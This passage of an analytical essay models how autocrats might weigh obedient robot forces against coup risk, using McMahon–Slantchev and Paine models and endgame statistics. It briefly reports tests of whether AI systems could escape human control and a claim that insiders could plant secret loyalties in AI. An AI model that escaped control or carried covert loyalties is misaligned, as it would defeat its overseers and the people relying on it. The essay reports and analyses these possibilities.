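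Chinese institutions also take the risk seriously in their technical work. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. Its preface calls for vigilance about whether self-improving AI could develop beyond human prediction and control. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. A Shanghai laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of the abilities that would make such an escape possible.

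Thorbecke, a columnist, thinks these efforts are more credible because the party's leadership is "notoriously obsessed with control" and has little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that threaten its power. This is a reasonable inference from how the party behaves, but Thorbecke does not cite any decision to delay or cancel a weapon.

Fear has not led China to slow down. The first priority in the same framework is promoting AI innovation and development. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September that countries coordinate the pace of advanced AI, Su said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. *AI futures* (2026), a commentary on *Nexus*, criticizes governments and corporations for treating AI as a competition between humans and ignoring a more important one. China's leaders seem to have noticed the other danger, but they have not given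 it priority over the competition between humans.

### Which humans?

"Human control" of armed machines can mean that an officer must approve every shot, and that officer can still refuse. It can also mean that ten thousand robots obey only the president, which leaves nobody who can refuse him. Both arrangements fit what Xinhua says Xi told Trump, and an autocrat could sincerely call for human control while wanting only the second.

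The American account of the same talks is slightly more specific. Thorbecke quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the leaders agreed AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Taken literally, this would keep a person involved in decisions during a war. But a government could easily argue that clearing protesters from a square was police work, not a major military action. The phrase also leaves open whether the person involved would be free to refuse.

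A rule that officers must approve each use of force at home and may reject unlawful orders would be better evidence that an autocrat wanted to preserve human judgement. Neither Xi's reported remarks nor Bessent's include such a rule. The army put General Xu Qinxian on trial after he used his own judgement in 1989.

An autocrat's fear of losing control could even make obedient machines arrive sooner. Tests of whether an AI system can escape human control help protect everyone, including people under dictators. They would also help a ruler find out whether his robots will obey him. He might refuse to deploy robots that failed, but he would have less reason to hold back once his robots passed.

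## How would a ruler weigh obedience against the loss of control?

Machines that cannot refuse orders help a ruler only if they remove more danger than they add. By a rough calculation from the forty endgames, a ruler with a one-in-five chance of facing an endgame would cut his risk of losing power by about three percentage points if his forces always obeyed. A small rise in the risk of a coup would cancel that gain. He may therefore have more reason to care about who commands the machines than about what they do to crowds.

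### How a threat can keep an army loyal

A ruler's protectors can also overthrow him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler who needs a strong army against dangerous enemies does not therefore run a high risk of a coup, as long as he knows how dangerous those enemies are.

Their model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses how competent a general to appoint, which social group to take him from, and how many resources to give the army. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever holds power after that faces a threat, which can be a foreign army or a revolt at home. A general who has seized power gets nothing if the threat defeats him.

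Let x be the army's strength compared with the ruler's own guards, and T the strength of the threat on the same scale. A coup succeeds with probability x/(x + 1), and the army defeats the threat with probability x/(x + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving the ruler is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if:

b × x/(x + T) ≥ x/(x + 1) × x/(x + T) − c

The table applies this to an army four times as strong as the guards. The other values (b = 0.25, c = 0.30, and threats of 1 and 4) come from McMahon and Slantchev's graphs.

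| | Weak threat | Strong threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a coup succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the army defeats the threat | 80% | 50% |
| Value of staying loyal | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| Value of a coup | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| The general's choice | Coup | Loyalty |

The general could seize power equally easily in both cases, but under a strong threat he would probably not keep it long enough to make the coup worthwhile.

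If the ruler knows how strong the threat is, he can always keep the army small enough to stay loyal. With these values, he could safely make it about 4.5 times as strong as his guards when the threat is strong, but only 2.2 times as strong when the threat is weak. No coups happen in this version of the model, although the army may be too weak to defeat the threat.

Coups become possible again when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who arms against a strong enemy gives the general enough force to take over if the enemy turns out to be weak. If the ruler arms only for a weak enemy, the army stays loyal but may lose to a strong one.

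McMahon and Slantchev point out that coups are less common in countries at war. This fits the model, although the studies that found the pattern explain it in other ways. A serious threat does not always keep an army loyal. Mali's army overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012 during a rebellion, which the new rulers then had to fight.

### When an army can stand aside

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general chooses between fighting for the ruler and overthrowing him. Paine adds the option of doing nothing, the choice that mattered most in many of the uprisings of 1989 and 2011. In Paine's model, a dictator decides whether to build a competent army or weaken it through coup-proofing. The army can then defend him, seize power, or let an uprising bring him down.

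Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because those armies may not defend them. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the ruler, even if it has no wish to replace him. Paine's main result is that such an army will fight for him only against a radical movement that threatens the regime's whole elite.

An example with invented numbers shows how the opposition's aims affect whether a general fights. Suppose his position is worth 100 to him, and fighting gives him a 60 percent chance of keeping it and a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Fighting is then worth 60. He does better by standing aside if a moderate opposition would leave him with a position worth 70, but by fighting if a radical one would leave him with only 10. In 2011, Egypt's generals were closer to the first situation and Syria's to the second.

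An army can also both abandon a ruler and take power itself. Sudan's army did so in April 2019, when it deserted Omar al-Bashir and set up a military council under the defence minister (Kingma Neu, 2021). Continued protests then forced it to share power with civilians. Kingma Neu argues that most research cannot explain why some armies only step aside while others take over, because it does not separate coups from other disloyalty.

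The two models differ on when a ruler should put competence first. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that he should always appoint the best general available and control him by limiting the army's resources, while Paine expects rulers to prioritize competence only in narrow circumstances. McMahon and Slantchev could trace what happened to 23 of the 27 senior commanders who served Saddam Hussein at the end of the Iran-Iraq war, and found that 19 had kept their posts or been promoted about two years later. This is weak evidence against Paine, because officers who have just fought a long foreign war for a ruler may not be the ones who would stand aside during a protest.

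### A force with no future of its own

Paine's reason for fearing a competent army does not apply to robots, because a robot has no job to gain under the next government. An autocrat could buy the most capable robots on the market without worrying that they would benefit from his fall. AI with aims of its own would be an exception.

The officers who command the robots do have a future, however. A robot force could survive a change of regime even more completely than an army, since robots would not resent a new government, which could use them the next day. An officer who could deliver ten thousand working robots would have a lot to offer the opposition, and he could deliver more of them if he switched them off before any fighting. But the new government might need only his codes, which would make him easier to discard than a general whose soldiers trust him personally.

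Machines could also make coups easier, because an officer with the codes for a large robot force would need to recruit fewer people. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, this would partly mean a lower c. If c fell from 0.30 to 0.15 in the example above, a coup under the strong threat would be worth 0.25 to the general, twice as much as loyalty.

The ruler would have to keep the force smaller. The table gives the greatest strength the force could have without provoking a coup, as a multiple of the strength of the ruler's guards.

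| Cost of a coup to the general | Weak threat | Strong threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.15 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

With the other values in McMahon and Slantchev's graphs, the best army for fighting the strong threat has a strength of 4. A ruler whose general faced the lower cost could safely build an army only about half that strong. Robots may therefore leave a cautious ruler with a weaker force than soldiers would, even if each robot fights better than a soldier.

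This applies only to officers who can command the robots by themselves. If only the ruler could unlock them, a coup would be harder for anyone else, but he would have to be awake, reachable and healthy whenever he needed the robots.

### What obedience is worth

Four quantities are enough for a rough estimate of how much a ruler gains from forces that never refuse:

- u is the chance that he faces an endgame during some period, such as the next ten years.
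- r is the chance that his army defects if he does.
- f1 is the chance that he falls if it defects.
- f0 is the chance that he falls if it obeys.

Perfect obedience then lowers his risk of losing power by u × r × (f1 − f0).

In the forty endgames that Croissant and colleagues identified, r = 21/40, f1 = 19/21 and f0 = 12/19. The gain is therefore 0.525 × (0.905 − 0.632) × u, or about 0.143u. If u is 0.2, the gain is 2.9 percentage points.

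That assumes machines would do no better than an obedient army, and obedient armies often failed to save their rulers. If machines made repression succeed every time, they would remove the whole risk of falling in an endgame, which was 31 in 40. The gain would then be 0.775u, or 15.5 percentage points if u is 0.2. This upper limit is probably far too high, because a ruler's own allies may remove him after a successful massacre.

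Machines are worth having only if they add less risk from all other sources, including hijackers, disloyal insiders and foreign suppliers, than they remove. If they do no better than an obedient army, they can add no more than 2.9 percentage points of risk over ten years, or roughly one chance in 350 each year. Nobody has run a large force of armed robots long enough to show that the risk is that low. A ruler cannot find out from a simulation either, because an officer who plans to betray him will behave well until he does.

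The estimate is seriously limited because the value of u is invented and the other rates come from rulers who were already in deep trouble. Those rates also aren't causal effects, since armies may abandon rulers who would have fallen anyway. According to *Appendix Mass Protests and the Military* (2018), when a campaign lasted several years, the researchers used only the year in which the army first decided what to do. The rates are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a ruler asks his soldiers to shoot for a second or third year.

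The gain stays between two and five points when doubtful cases are reclassified or left out. Without East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Tunisia, and with Romania counted as repression, it falls from 2.9 points to 2.1. It also falls to 2.1 without the six coups, which remove the ruler by definition. It rises to 4.8 if the four cases in which soldiers obeyed at first and then stopped are counted as defections. But the gain would double if u were 0.4 instead of 0.2.

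Machines could also lower u, the chance of an endgame, by frightening people into staying at home. Suppose they halved it from 0.2 to 0.1 and did no better than an obedient army in the endgames that remained. The ruler's risk of falling in an endgame would drop 9.2 points, from 15.5 percent to 6.3 percent, with about two-thirds of the drop coming from protests that never started. Most of this benefit would disappear if people expected the machines to fail or to change hands.

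### Coups could matter more than crowds

According to research that McMahon and Slantchev cite, coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Even a modest effect of machines that cannot refuse orders on the risk of a coup could therefore matter more to a ruler than a large effect on the control of crowds.

Suppose the ruler also has a 10 percent chance (another invented figure) of losing power in a coup over the same ten years. The table adds the effect of machines on coups to the 2.9 points gained from obedience. It treats the two risks as separate, although mass protest sometimes prompts a coup.

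| What machines do to the risk of a coup | New risk of a coup | Ruler's total risk of losing power |
|---|---|---|
| Halve it | 5% | Falls by 7.9 points |
| Leave it unchanged | 10% | Falls by 2.9 points |
| Raise it by about three-tenths | 12.9% | Stays the same |
| Double it | 20% | Rises by 7.1 points |

Machines would lower the risk by removing officers who might plot. A captain who commands no soldiers cannot lead them to the presidential palace.

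But soldiers' reluctance to obey also protects rulers. Forethought notes that soldiers often refuse orders to help with a coup, which is one reason coups fail. If a ruler replaced soldiers with robots that would fire on a crowd when ordered, those robots would also carry out a coup for a general or anyone else who took over the codes.

A ruler may be especially vulnerable to a coup while machines are replacing his soldiers. *Preventing Coups d'état*, which combines data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies, finds that creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Those forces were human, but officers about to lose their commands to robots would have at least as much reason to act quickly, and the ruler would face this danger before the robots were ready to defend him.

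Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that rulers who took precautions still ran a constant risk of being overthrown in one. Plotters tended to strike just after a change of power, or once a long-serving ruler had become a lame duck. If this also holds elsewhere, a ruler would do best to introduce machines in the middle of a secure reign. Coups were also more likely to succeed when the central military leadership supported them, and those commanders are the most likely to hold the codes for a robot army.

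### Which rulers would gain the most?

The value of obedience depends heavily on how likely an endgame is. The second column lists assumed chances, and the last two columns show the results of the formulas above.

| Ruler | Assumed chance of an endgame | Gain if machines match an obedient army | Gain if machines always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure party regime | 5% | 0.7 points | 3.9 points |
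| Small state under some pressure | 20% | 2.9 points | 15.5 points |
| Ruler already in an endgame | 100% | 14.3 points | 77.5 points |

A ruler near collapse has the most to gain from obedience and can accept the most risk. If he has just learned that his generals will refuse orders, as Sheikh Hasina did in 2024, then r is 1 and obedience is worth about 27 points instead of 14. He would then have good reason to use robots he would never have trusted in quieter times.

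A desperate ruler would also struggle to get robots in time. Hasina left the country less than a day after learning that the army would not hold the crowd back. Any officer who ran the robots could also see that the ruler was about to lose, and would have little reason to stay loyal. The ruler might hire foreigners who bring their own drones, as Haiti's government did against its gangs, but he would probably have to do so before his troubles became obvious.

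A secure party regime gains very little from obedient robots and could lose a protection it already has. McMahon and Slantchev suggest in passing that the armies of the Soviet Union, North Korea and China may have stayed out of politics because they were too large and complex for any general to organise a coup. They doubt that this helps many governments, since few countries have enough people for such an army. A robot force run by a few hundred people would be large but not hard to organise against the party. Such a regime may still want robots for war, and it need not worry about a foreign supplier if it has its own AI industry.

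Party leaders may also disagree about who should control the machines. Honecker said that he was resigning in October 1989 because of poor health, but Croissant and colleagues write that other members of the communist elite had pressed him to go because they feared his hard line would bring them all down. Removing him would have been harder if the country had had robots under his personal command. Forethought observes that an autocratic head of state could use loyal AI to consolidate power much as an elected leader could. An autocrat's colleagues therefore have reasons to insist on shared control, even if it makes the machines slower to use against a crowd.

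When a small state buys robots from abroad, how much control its ruler loses depends largely on whether he already relies on a foreign protector. General Tchiani in Niger needed Russian troops to defeat a mutiny in 2026, so Russian robots would add little to Moscow's power over him. A ruler with his own army and no foreign protector would become newly dependent on the seller.

That dependence could remove a large part of the benefit. Suppose the supplier has a one-in-five chance of switching the robots off during an endgame, and the ruler always falls when this happens because he has dismissed his soldiers. With u at 0.2, the gain from obedience drops from 2.9 points to 1.4. Keeping some soldiers would limit the damage.

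The ruler would also find it hard to check whom his robots would obey. Forethought thinks that rival powers probably have insiders in each other's leading AI projects and could use them to plant secret loyalties in the AI systems. A small state could therefore buy robots from one great power and find that they obeyed another.

### Soldiers and machines that check each other

A ruler could keep an army of soldiers and an army of robots under separate commanders, so that the robots deter a mutiny and the soldiers can stop anyone who misuses the robots. This would be a new form of counterbalancing, and research on the older forms gives some idea of how it might work.

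*Preventing Coups d'état* finds that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for the different forces to coordinate. Robots ordered to guard the palace would not need a reason, and they would not wait to see who was winning, as human guards may. The ruler would still have to reward soldiers for resisting a coup by the robots' commander, but the soldiers would have a strong interest in resisting if they expected to lose their jobs under a new ruler who needed only machines.

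According to the same research, counterbalancing does not reduce the number of coup attempts and can provoke them. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin says that counterbalancing causes resentment within the armed forces and makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. If the robots' commander attempted a coup and failed, the result could be a battle in the capital between soldiers and machines.

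To be an effective check, the soldiers need some way to stop the robots, such as control of the batteries, ammunition or depots. But soldiers who control the batteries can also refuse to charge them before a crackdown. The ruler would gain protection against a coup but lose some of the obedience he bought the machines to get.

With the numbers used earlier, the ruler would lose about 1.4 of the 2.9 points if soldiers' control of the depots made the machines half as useful against crowds. He would still gain overall if that control also cut his risk of a coup by more than 1.4 points. A ruler already in an endgame would lose about 7 points and might decide differently.

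### Machines that could not take the palace

McMahon and Slantchev write that some weapons, such as submarines and fighter jets, are useful in a war but not in a coup. An autocrat would like the domestic equivalent, a machine that can clear protesters from a square but cannot capture him.

Tear-gas drones come close to being a force that can suppress a crowd but not overthrow the ruler. They could scatter protesters, who are usually unarmed, and still lose to a few hundred palace guards with rifles. Fixed turrets are another possibility, since whoever seizes their controls cannot drive them to the ruler's residence. Such physical limits are safer for him than software that keeps a robot out of certain streets, because an insider might be able to change the software.

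A machine that could not operate near the palace would be useless when the ruler most needed it, because the crowds that bring down rulers often gather where the rulers live and work. In Bucharest in 1989 the crowd was outside the party headquarters while Ceaușescu was inside, and in Dhaka in 2024 it was marching towards Hasina's residence.

Gas may also fail against people determined to stay, and it would do little against armed rebels. A ruler who expected to face either would want deadlier machines, which would be more dangerous to him if someone turned them against him. Even if gas worked, he would depend more than before on the commander of his human guards.
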